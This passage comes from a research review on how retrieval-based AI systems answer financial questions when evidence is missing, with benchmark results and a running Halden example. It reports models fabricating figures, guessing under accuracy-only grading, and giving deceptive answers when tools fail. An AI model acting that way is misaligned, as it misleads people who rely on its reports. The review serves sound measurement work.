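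Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. They also want popular benchmarks to include the penalty, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but might still score it below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

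Grading on accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often models answer wrongly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of that model before release, includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, the older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer GPT-5 thinking mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, which implies that it declined about half the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the average scores would be −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for GPT-5 thinking mini.

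Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The derivation holds for any model, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. Accuracy scores in most of the retrieval studies described above have the same flaw, since a system that declined an unanswerable question would score no better than one that made up a figure.

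This explanation shows which behaviour earns the best score, but not that benchmark scores cause the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare the results. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, through the reward models that score a model's answers during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers than to accurate ones, training will push the model towards detailed fabrications, though this is also an argument rather than an experimental result.

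### Training on problems that always have an answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Much of their training uses problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for declining to answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models abstain less. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, some about events after a model's training, and some whose context lacks a key detail. Some were ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted, which is like asking for Halden's margin after deleting its income statement. The main measure, abstention recall, is the share of questions calling for abstention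 on which the model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were adapted from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less often on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their reasoning training. In one case, the reasoning model made up the information missing from a word problem and then solved it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but it abstained only as often as before or less.

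Doubts often appeared in the intermediate steps but not in the final answer. In a financial system that shows only the final answer, the user would see a definite margin without the doubts about it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers had released after each stage of training. In the early stages, abstention improved for most types of question but worsened when the context lacked a key detail, as it can after a failed search. The sharpest fall came when the model learned from examples of how to follow instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few prompts with missing information. Abstention also fell in the final stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems.

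The evidence is not uniform. Giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects, and instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each answer was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample. The main comparison covers only two pairs of models, and newer models have long since surpassed them.

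OpenAI's later results suggest that the rewards used in training matter more than reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because confidence earns a high reward. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave it tasks that it could not complete, sometimes by disabling tools or removing important content, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. OpenAI then tested the model on a benchmark of questions about charts with the images removed. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. When browsing tools were broken, the rate of deceptive answers was 61 percent for o3 and 11 percent for GPT-5.

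The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where recall rose from 44 to 53 percent. GPT-5 still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined to answer. The tests with removed images and broken tools closely resemble the tasks in GPT-5's training, so the model may have learned to recognise those situations better than missing evidence in general. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new rewards.

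OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a task normally requires a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that the tool was unavailable. However, a missing tool is easier to notice than a gap in passages that look relevant, like those in the Halden case.

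### Retrieved text that makes a model readier to answer

Relevant-looking passages may themselves make a model less likely to decline. Joren and colleagues, whose definition of sufficient context appears above, studied this with three public sets of questions:

- FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time. Joren and colleagues used 452 of them, with text from web pages that the dataset's creators had chosen to support the answers.
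- Musique has questions that require two to four linked facts. They used 500, each with 20 short texts.
- HotpotQA has questions based on Wikipedia. They used 500, each with the top five search results.

They asked the models these questions with and without the retrieved text, and used another model to label each context as sufficient or insufficient. They classed every response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here meant a wrong answer. Correct answers counted as correct even when the context didn't support them, so the results understate how often models went beyond the evidence.

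When given retrieved text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

These totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model should decline less often once it has the information it needs. The paper doesn't name the question set behind the percentages, but Gemini's 100 percent matches its result on FreshQA, where 77.4 percent of the contexts were sufficient. On that set, a model that answered every question with sufficient context and declined the rest would have declined 22.6 percent, only slightly more than Gemini's 18.6 percent.

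Gemini declined every FreshQA question when it had no retrieved text. When the retrieved text was insufficient, it answered 41.2 percent of the questions correctly, so it must have attempted at least that many. The incomplete evidence made Gemini more likely to answer, but the text came from web pages on the subject of each question, so the result doesn't show that unrelated text would have the same effect.

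Not every model responds this way. With retrieved text, Mistral 7B, a small model, abstained less on Musique (11.8 percent, down from 29.8) but slightly more on HotpotQA (9.2 percent, up from 7.6). It gave wrong answers less often on both. Retrieval can reduce abstention and errors at the same time, so a lower abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is inventing more.

Joren and colleagues also tested five models on 115 harder questions whose contexts people had labelled as sufficient or insufficient. When the context was insufficient, the models abstained in 50 to 73 percent of cases and gave wrong answers in 15 to 40 percent. All the models date from 2024. More recent tests show large differences between models, even when the missing evidence is obvious. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models what people were saying in reply to a social media post, but gave them only the post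 and the number of likes and replies. When answering in ordinary prose, Claude Opus 4.8 never described the unseen replies, GPT-5.5 described them in 2 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described them in 98 percent. Usman did not repeat the question without the post, so this test doesn't show whether the post encouraged the models to answer.

### Right answers without sufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues report that the leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions in the three public question sets correctly when the context was insufficient. They think most of these answers came from parametric memory, since the models could also answer many of the questions without any retrieved text. But some correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer that way.

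Some of the remaining questions were easy to guess. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder. For other questions, the text contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from memory. One question asked about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* who had also played a role in the television series *Married... with Children*, but the text listed only the film's actresses, not their television roles. Models also sometimes picked the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. In addition, the automatic labels for contexts and answers contained errors.

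This success rate is unlikely to carry over to financial figures. On the 115 harder questions, which depended more on the context, the models were right in only 8 to 23 percent of cases with insufficient context. A model has a good chance of correctly guessing whether Halden's margin fell in 2025, but to guess the operating income it has to choose from thousands of plausible amounts. A benchmark with many yes-or-no questions about trends could therefore make unsupported answers look much safer than they are.

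### Figures from parametric memory

If a model's training data included a company's figures, the model can fill a gap in the retrieved context from what it learned in training. The figure it gives may be correct, out of date, or a plausible amount that never appeared in any document.

Kalai and colleagues explain how training on accurate text can still lead a model to state falsehoods. They start with birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model can state a famous person's birthday because the date appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear in the training data only once or not at all.

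Their analysis links the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that never appear. A model trained to imitate such text learns what a birthday looks like and produces one even for people whose dates it never saw. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99 percent probability

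$$\text{error rate}\;\geq\;s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies, and is usually small after the initial training. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 100 million examples and δ equal to zero, the model will get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong.

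Few documents mention a small company's operating income for a particular year, just as few mention an ordinary person's birthday. But the previous year's income and the usual margins in the industry narrow the range of likely amounts. An invented income may therefore be closer to the truth than an invented birthday, which makes it harder to spot.

The result applies to a model after its initial training on text, before developers teach it how to respond to users. Kalai and colleagues stress that a finished system need not make such errors. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none. Their theorem explains why a model's memory contains false figures, but not why the model would give one instead of declining to answer.

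The evidence on that second point is indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less on FreshQA questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. A model that knows more may also have more outdated answers to give, although this correlation doesn't prove it. But in the small tests by Mansouri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini declined to answer after they removed its financial data tools.

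When retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model sometimes follows the text. Joren and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and others in which changes to the retrieved text made a model's answers unreliable on questions it could answer correctly without retrieval. In finance, a model that learned an old figure in training might still give a different one from the wrong year's filing.

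All these experiments score the final answer, which doesn't show where a figure came from. The model might have remembered, calculated or invented an amount that is absent from the retrieved passages. To find out, a researcher could ask the same question several times without documents and check whether the model kept giving the same amount, or change a figure in the retrieved text and check which version the model used. Halden's 11 percent doesn't need these tests because both inputs came from the retrieved passages.

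### Forms with no room for "not found"

In many financial systems, the model has to fill in a form rather than write an answer in prose. The form is often in JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. It might require a company's revenue, operating income and margin trend, with no way to mark any of them as missing.

Usman tested how the answer format affects invention by changing only the format and keeping the question and source material the same. One version required two to four sentences of prose. Another required JSON but allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field. The strictest version required an overall sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, and had no option for reporting missing evidence.

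The source material was the social media post described above. In one example, the post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the model was not given the text of any reply, so any definite description of the replies was fabricated. A program could detect these fabrications in the JSON answers, while another model judged the prose answers.

| Share of answers with fabricated content | Prose | JSON with a "not found" option | JSON with required fields only |
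|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence that a form can cause a model to invent content comes from GPT-5.5. It fabricated content in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose. When it had to fill in required fields, it did so in all 40, choosing a sentiment and listing themes from replies it had never seen. It fabricated nothing when the form offered a "not found" option.

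The other results support a narrower conclusion than Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination. The open-weight models already invented content in most of their prose answers, so the form could add little. Sonnet fabricated slightly less in JSON than in prose. When every field was required, Haiku refused to fill in the form and explained why, so it fabricated nothing. Opus also refused in most trials.

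Adding a "not found" option worked well only for GPT-5.5 and Opus. Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that blocked any output that didn't fit the form. The option was available in every field, yet all five models fabricated content in every trial. They never used the option for sentiment, themes or reaction, but two of them used it 12 times in total for the level of controversy. Those two models could therefore produce the option, but the experiment doesn't show why they used it only in that field.

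Written instructions often failed as well. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when they had no reactions to work from. When the models had to fill in a form with required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. It stopped all fabrication by Phi-4, an open-weight model, while Opus did not fabricate with or without it. Each model had only ten trials, but a company that relies on such an instruction should test it again after switching from prose to a form.

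Usman repeated the main experiment with customer support tickets that recorded a call but had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing in prose or with the "not found" option, and fabricated content in every form with required fields. It always chose a sentiment for the customer, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials but never invented the customer's words. The quotation field accepted any text, and the model wrote "no quote available" there. The three Claude models fabricated nothing in any format, including Sonnet, which had described the unseen replies in nearly every trial of the other experiment. A model's behaviour on one kind of form thus does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

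Usman did not test company filings or numeric fields. The nearest equivalent in finance is a field that requires a choice from a fixed list. If a form has a field for Halden's margin with the options "rising", "stable" and "falling", and the 2025 operating income is missing, a model like GPT-5.5 will probably choose one anyway. A comments field would leave room to note that the evidence is missing.

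A model's response to a field that requires a number is harder to predict. Like a fixed list, the field leaves no room for a disclaimer, but an exact amount is also a specific claim, like the quotation that GPT-5.5 declined to invent. The model might enter the previous year's figure of 462 million, or it might enter zero, which other software could read as a real result. Only a test on forms with numerical fields could show how often each happens.

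Allowing an empty value, with a separate field for the reason, would at least let the model report that a figure is missing. The developer would still have to check that the chosen model uses this option, and only when the figure is missing. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every ticket form correctly when they had the transcript, so their refusals didn't come from general caution.

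A refusal written in prose can stop a program that expects JSON, which may tempt developers to retry until the model fills in the form. With the support tickets, Opus avoided this problem by returning JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. If a model replied this way about Halden, software could read the reply and run another search for the 2025 operating income.

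## How often do models answer financial questions without the evidence?

Halden's 11 percent is a single false acceptance. To measure how often a system makes this error, a researcher has to establish for every question whether the retrieved context was sufficient. The rate is then

$$\text{false acceptance rate}=\frac{\text{questions answered despite insufficient context}}{\text{all questions with insufficient context}}$$

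Few studies of financial questions report both numbers. Some count every wrong answer, whatever the cause, and some count refusals as errors. Others remove all the documents, so the model should decline every question. To interpret a percentage from any of these studies, the reader needs to know what it is a percentage of.

### FinanceBench and its 81 percent

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) reported in *FinanceBench* that GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, "incorrectly answered or refused to answer" 81 percent of financial questions when it used a retrieval system.

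Islam and colleagues assembled 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States, with answers and evidence from filings released between 2015 and 2023. They tested 16 configurations on 150 of these questions, each configuration combining a model, a way of supplying the documents and an order for the prompt. Fifty were standard analyst questions, such as whether a company had paid a dividend in the last year. Annotators with a background in finance wrote another 50 about particular filings, and the last 50 were generated by software from figures in the financial statements. The researchers labelled all 2,400 answers by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer, using the last label for answers which explicitly stated that the model lacked the information.

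The main results cover eight configurations, with 150 answers in each:

| Model and what it received | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no documents | 14 | 5 | 131 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, search across all filings | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| Llama 2, search across all filings | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, search within the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| Llama 2, search within the right filing | 62 | 81 | 7 |
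| GPT-4-Turbo, whole filing in the prompt | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude 2, whole filing in the prompt | 114 | 32 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, the exact pages needed | 128 | 22 | 0 |

(The paper prints 126 refusals in the first row, which leaves five answers unaccounted for. Its column total implies 131.)

The 81 percent comes from the second row, where GPT-4-Turbo failed on 121 of 150 questions, with 20 wrong answers and 101 refusals. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also failed 121 times with the same search, but 104 of its failures were wrong answers. Llama 2 therefore gave a wrong answer to 69 percent of the questions, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. Among the questions each model attempted, Llama 2 was wrong on 78 percent and GPT-4-Turbo on 41 percent. This difference matters far more than the shared failure rate to someone who acts on the answers.

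Better access to the evidence mostly turned GPT-4-Turbo's refusals into correct answers. As the search narrowed from all the filings to the right filing and then to the right pages, its refusals fell from 101 to 58 to 0. Its wrong answers changed little, from 20 to 17 to 22. Missing evidence can't explain the last 22 wrong answers, because the model had the pages it needed. It may have misread a table or miscalculated, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reference answers are disputable.

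For the same reason, the 20 wrong answers in the second row may not all be inventions. Islam and colleagues did not report whether each search had found the right page, so some of the 20 may be misreadings of the correct evidence, and some of the 101 refusals may be false refusals. In the first row, where GPT-4-Turbo had no documents, it gave only 5 wrong answers. With search across all the filings, it gave 15 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones, which fits the earlier evidence that incomplete context can make a model more likely to answer.

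Even the order of the prompt changed the results. When the prompt contained the whole filing followed by the question, GPT-4-Turbo answered 78 percent of questions correctly, compared with 25 percent when the question came first. Claude 2 fell from 76 to 37 percent with the same change. These rates therefore depend on the whole set-up, not only on the model.

Islam and colleagues ran their tests in November 2023, so the scores are out of date. A year later, *Greenback Bears and Fiscal Hawks* (2024) reached 55 percent correct with a search across all the filings. It had a model rewrite each question, put the name of the source file at the top of each passage, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and used an embedding model adapted to finance. This score can't be compared with the 13 and 69 percent because it doesn't show how the other 45 percent divides between wrong answers and refusals. Researchers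 still use the questions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, included them in a test of whether improvements to the software around a model still hold when the test's format changes.

### FailSafeQA and the missing document

In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld the evidence, so there was no doubt that it was missing. Their test, FailSafeQA, has 220 cases built from the 10-K filings of US companies. Each case pairs a long extract from a filing, usually more than 16,000 tokens, with a model-written request about it. About five in six requests are questions, and the rest ask for a piece of writing, such as a blog post.

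Two conditions test whether a model correctly says that it cannot answer from what it has received. In one, the prompt keeps its usual wording but the document is missing, as it would be after a failed upload. In the other, the prompt contains an unrelated filing. Kamble and colleagues paired filings with requests at random and checked by hand that they didn't match. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated each reply from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass.

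The context grounding score, *G*, is the share of passes across both conditions:

$$G=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i^{\text{missing}}+c_i^{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

Here *n* is 220, and each *c* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the score averages 440 replies. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 51 percent of the cases with no document and 67 percent of those with the wrong one, which gives a *G* of 0.59. Kamble and colleagues write that o3-mini "fabricated information in 41% of tested cases". That figure covers only requests for which the model had no usable document, not all financial questions, and a low rating could also mean that a reply was irrelevant.

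They tested 24 models. The table shows five of them, with the share of replies that passed:

| Model | No document | Wrong document | *G* | *G*, questions only | *G*, writing tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
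| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Palmyra-Fin, the top scorer, is made by Writer, which employs Kamble and colleagues, so anyone using this ranking to choose a model would want an outside test first. The runner-up, Qwen2.5-32B, comes from the same family as the judge model, although the judge model itself scored only 0.64 on the test.

All 24 models did worse on writing tasks than on questions. Asking for a newsletter paragraph about Halden's 2025 margin is therefore riskier than asking what the margin was, at least when the filing is missing from the retrieved documents. Kamble and colleagues suggest having the model answer a factual question first and then write the text from that answer, but they did not test this.

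The reasoning models scored poorly, with none above 0.59, in line with the *AbstentionBench* results described earlier. DeepSeek's reasoning model built on Qwen 32B scored 0.39, about half the score of Qwen's own version. Kamble and colleagues also measured how often a model that had the right document gave an acceptable answer to every variant of a request, including misspelled versions and one with scanning errors in the filing. On this measure, o3-mini came first of all 24 models with 0.90, against 0.83 for Palmyra-Fin. A buyer who looked only at that score would have picked a model that failed on two in five requests without a usable document.

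Neither condition reproduces the Halden case, where only one figure was missing. A wholly absent document is easier to recognise than a partly missing one. Kamble and colleagues point out that ordinary software can detect an empty upload before the model sees the request. Finding one missing figure requires reading the passages and working out what the question needs, so results on partly missing documents could well be worse.

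Models don't always decline to answer, even when it is easy to recognise that evidence is missing. Of the 24 models, 23 passed less often with no document than with the wrong one. Without a document, a model may treat the request as a general knowledge question and answer from what it learned in training.

### Answers from a service in use

The tests so far used questions that researchers had chosen. Cho and colleagues, whose K-FinHallu benchmark mainly tests detectors, also published figures from a field test of a RAG-based financial chatbot in South Korea. Human assessors read 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as errors. This was a broad category that included outdated source documents, poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and answers that needed trimming. Experts then inspected 434 of the 960 in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Extending that share to all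 the flagged answers gives

$$\frac{960}{2265}\times\frac{224}{434}\approx 0.424\times 0.516\approx 0.219$$

or 21.9 percent of all the chatbot's answers.

The estimate assumes that the 434 inspected errors were typical of the 960 flagged answers. If the experts had started with the most suspicious cases, the true rate would be lower. The rate would be 9.9 percent if none of the other 526 flagged answers was a hallucination, and 33.1 percent if all of them were. Both limits assume that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the 1,305 answers they didn't flag.

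The 224 confirmed cases break down as follows:

- 82 (37 percent) added something that the passages didn't support. In 73 of these it was a made-up detail, and in 9 an opinion.
- 65 (29 percent) were false acceptances.
- 45 (20 percent) contradicted the passages or the earlier conversation. Only 22 of these were errors in a number.
- 21 (9 percent) didn't address the question.
- 11 (5 percent) were false refusals.

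These are percentages of the confirmed hallucinations. Multiplying them by the overall estimate of 21.9 percent gives false acceptances in about 6.3 percent of all answers and unsupported additions in about 8 percent. False refusals contain no invented information, and excluding them lowers the overall estimate to 20.8 percent.

Even the 6.3 percent isn't a false acceptance rate as defined above, because the number of questions for which the search failed is unknown. If the search failed for 10 percent of questions, the chatbot answered 63 percent of those anyway. If it failed for 30 percent, the chatbot answered only 21 percent of them. The chatbot would need a model that declines more often in the first case and a better search in the second.

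The field test covers only one service, and Cho and colleagues warn that the mix of errors may change with the service's settings. The test is still valuable because its questions came from actual use and people judged the answers. The low number of numerical errors probably reflects the subject. Consumers ask about conditions and procedures more often than an analyst reading a 10-K would, and an invented exception to a lending rule contains no figure to check.

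### Opposite errors on the same questions

In a separate test, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write their own answers to 404 questions from the benchmark. Each question came with a conversation and a set of retrieved passages. For some questions, the passages covered a similar subject but lacked the answer. These questions are much closer to the Halden case than an empty prompt is. A program detected refusals by searching for key phrases, and GPT-5-mini judged the remaining answers.

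| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 186 | 3 |
| False acceptances | 14 | 44 |
| Contradictory, unsupported or irrelevant answers | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 214 | 68 |

Cho and colleagues don't give separate totals for the questions with and without evidence, but other results in the paper reveal them. Every accuracy they report for recognising a correct refusal is a multiple of 1/52, so 52 of the 404 questions lacked evidence and 352 had it. (The paper also says that about 9.7 percent of its samples are unanswerable. That would be only 39 of the 404, fewer than the 44 false acceptances by Gemini.)

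With these denominators, GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 of 352 answerable questions (53 percent) and wrongly answered 14 of 52 unanswerable ones (27 percent). Gemini wrongly refused 3 of 352 (under 1 percent) and wrongly answered 44 of 52 (85 percent). Because only 52 questions were unanswerable, chance alone could move either false acceptance rate by about ten percentage points, but it couldn't account for the 58-point gap between them.

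The totals in the bottom row are a misleading measure of how often each model invents answers. GPT-4o's total is three times Gemini's because Cho and colleagues count false refusals as hallucinations. Without false refusals, GPT-4o has 28 hallucinations and Gemini has 65. FinanceBench's 81 percent has the same problem, though Cho and colleagues tested newer models in another language.

GPT-4o's high false refusal rate may be overstated, because a search for key phrases can mistake a good answer with a caveat, such as "the document does not give the date, but the limit is 50 million won", for a refusal. The rate also doesn't match GPT-4o's behaviour in FailSafeQA, where it failed to decline more than half of the requests without a usable document. The two tests differ in language, prompt and the kind of gap in the evidence, any of which might explain the mismatch. How often a model declines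 in one system is therefore a poor guide to how often it will decline in another.

### What is known about the models of 2026

All the models in these tests are at least a generation old, apart from the unnamed one in the Korean chatbot. Newer models answer far more financial questions correctly, but most benchmarks that track them give only a single score.

*CorpFin* (2026), from the model-comparison company Vals AI, tests how well models understand long credit agreements. Claude Opus 5 led with 73.19 percent in August 2026, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 71.83 percent. The best model therefore failed on about 27 percent of the questions, but the results don't separate wrong answers from refusals. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on *CorpFin* because the scores had levelled off. Its *Finance Agent v2* gives models an entry-level analyst's work on company filings and compares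 them by accuracy, cost and speed.

Zhang (2026) argues in *FrontierFinance* that current models have largely mastered extracting figures, and sets harder tasks from investment research. The test has 220 requests and 11,543 marking criteria. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2 percent, and a system from Samaya AI, the company behind the benchmark, scored 56.0 percent. These scores are a poor measure of how often models invent content, because a long answer can also lose marks for omissions. Fin-RATE, the test on 2,472 filings described earlier, has a related problem because Jiang and colleagues give hallucinated content and empty answers the same "failure" grade.

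Some recent finance tests include questions that a model should decline. *RealFin* (2026) removes necessary information from multiple-choice questions and replaces the correct option with "none of the above". Most models still picked one of the other options, and GPT-5.1-mini was among those whose accuracy dropped sharply. But choosing from a list differs from writing an answer based on retrieved passages, and the list itself may encourage guessing. *Show Your Work* (2026) tests small open models on SEC filings, and the correct answer to 125 of its 1,000 questions is "not found".

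The best direct measurements of recent RAG systems come from outside finance. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) chose 400 questions from each of three sets and deleted the passages that supported the answers. It compared two systems in which a model directs its own search. The one that mixed keyword and vector search declined to answer 76.7 percent of the time and gave wrong, unsupported answers 12.8 percent of the time. The other, which searched for exact combinations of words, declined 82.8 percent of the time and gave such answers 8.3 percent of the time. The paper's explanation is that repeated empty results from an exact search are a clear sign of missing evidence, while a vector search always returns something similar.

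The remaining answers, about 10 and 9 percent, were correct even though the evidence was missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* counts these separately from hallucinations. The stricter rule described earlier counts them as false acceptances too, which raises the two rates to 23 and 17 percent.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products on 3,000 questions each, including a few designed so that the documents lacked the answer. On these, Google's Gemini with its file search answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's system in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Gemini declined only four times in the whole test. Declining so rarely hardly mattered on the other questions, since it gave just 70 wrong answers in all. A company that tested the product only on questions its documents could answer would see an error rate of about 2 percent and would not find out that the system also answers almost every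 question they can't.

These products differ as much as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash do on the Korean questions. So newer systems still vary in how often they decline to answer when the evidence is missing, though some decline most of the time. None of these results gives a false acceptance rate for a current frontier model on company filings with a passage missing.

### Percentages of different things

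The table collects the main rates at which systems gave wrong or unsupported answers. The last two rows are not about finance.

| Source | System | Rate | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, search across all filings | 13% wrong | 150 questions, whether or not the search found the evidence |
| Islam and colleagues | Llama 2, same search | 69% wrong | The same 150 questions |
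| Kamble and colleagues | Palmyra-Fin, o3-mini, GPT-4o | 20%, 41%, 53% failed to decline properly | 440 replies with no document or the wrong one |
| Cho and colleagues, field test | Korean chatbot | 21.9% hallucinated (estimate) | All 2,265 answers, with false refusals counted as hallucinations |
| Cho and colleagues, free generation | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27%, 85% answered | 52 questions whose passages lacked the answer |
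| *Rethinking Agentic RAG* | Two self-directed search systems | 17%, 23% answered | 400 questions from each of three sets, with the evidence deleted |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI, Gemini | 17%, 22%, 98% answered | 54 trials on gaps in the documents |

The third column doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo, at 13 percent, invents less than GPT-4o, at 53 percent, because only GPT-4-Turbo's rate includes questions for which the model had the evidence. The tests also differ in what they give the model when the evidence is missing. It may get an empty prompt, an unrelated filing or ten passages on nearly the right subject, and GPT-4o's two rates in the table show how much the result can depend on which one a test uses. The studies also treat lucky or remembered answers differently. Islam and colleagues would accept a correct margin for Halden that the model had recalled from training,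 while the free-generation test would count it as a false acceptance.

The same system can have very different error rates depending on the denominator. Suppose Halden's chatbot for investors receives 1,000 questions. The search misses the evidence for 100 of them, and the chatbot answers 60 of those anyway. It also hallucinates in 90 other answers. The 60 false acceptances are 60 percent of the questions without evidence, 6 percent of all questions, and 40 percent of the 150 hallucinations.

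Now suppose Halden improves the search so that it misses the evidence for only 50 questions, and the chatbot answers 30 of them. If the other 90 hallucinations remain, the second figure halves to 3 percent and the third drops to 25 percent. The first is still 60 percent, because the better search doesn't change how often the model answers when the evidence is missing.

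## Can a system tell that its context is insufficient and decline to answer?

A developer can reduce false acceptances by adding a check between the search and the answer. It tests whether the retrieved passages support a definite answer to the question, and stops the model from answering if they don't. These checks catch many gaps, but they also block questions that the model would have answered correctly.

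### Judging the context before there is an answer

Joren and colleagues turned their definition of sufficient context into a prompt for a model they call a rater. The rater receives the question and the passages but no proposed answer. It lists the smaller questions that must be settled first, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and answers each from the passages. It then labels the context 1 (sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). For Halden, the list would include operating income for fiscal 2025, which the passages don't give, so the label should be 0.

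To test the rater, people labelled whether the context was sufficient in 115 question-context pairs from four public, general-purpose datasets, none specific to finance. Many contexts named the right person or place but lacked the needed fact. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label in 93 percent of cases. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly judged four contexts sufficient and four insufficient. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96 percent.

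A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88 percent. It read the context in blocks of 1,600 tokens (word-pieces) and accepted the context if any single block was sufficient. It could therefore reject a sufficient Halden context that had the revenue in one block and the operating income in the next.

A simpler check uses the search scores. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax-document system that declines to answer when the best passage's similarity score falls below a threshold. This can catch questions about subjects the collection doesn't cover, but it would probably miss Halden's gap, because a passage about operating income in 2024 closely matches a question about 2025. *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (2026) warns of the same problem in banking, where a closely related passage may describe the wrong product.

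Telling a model to decline is unreliable. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Each model still answered 40 to 99 percent of the 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the 300 with sufficient evidence. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to frontier models.

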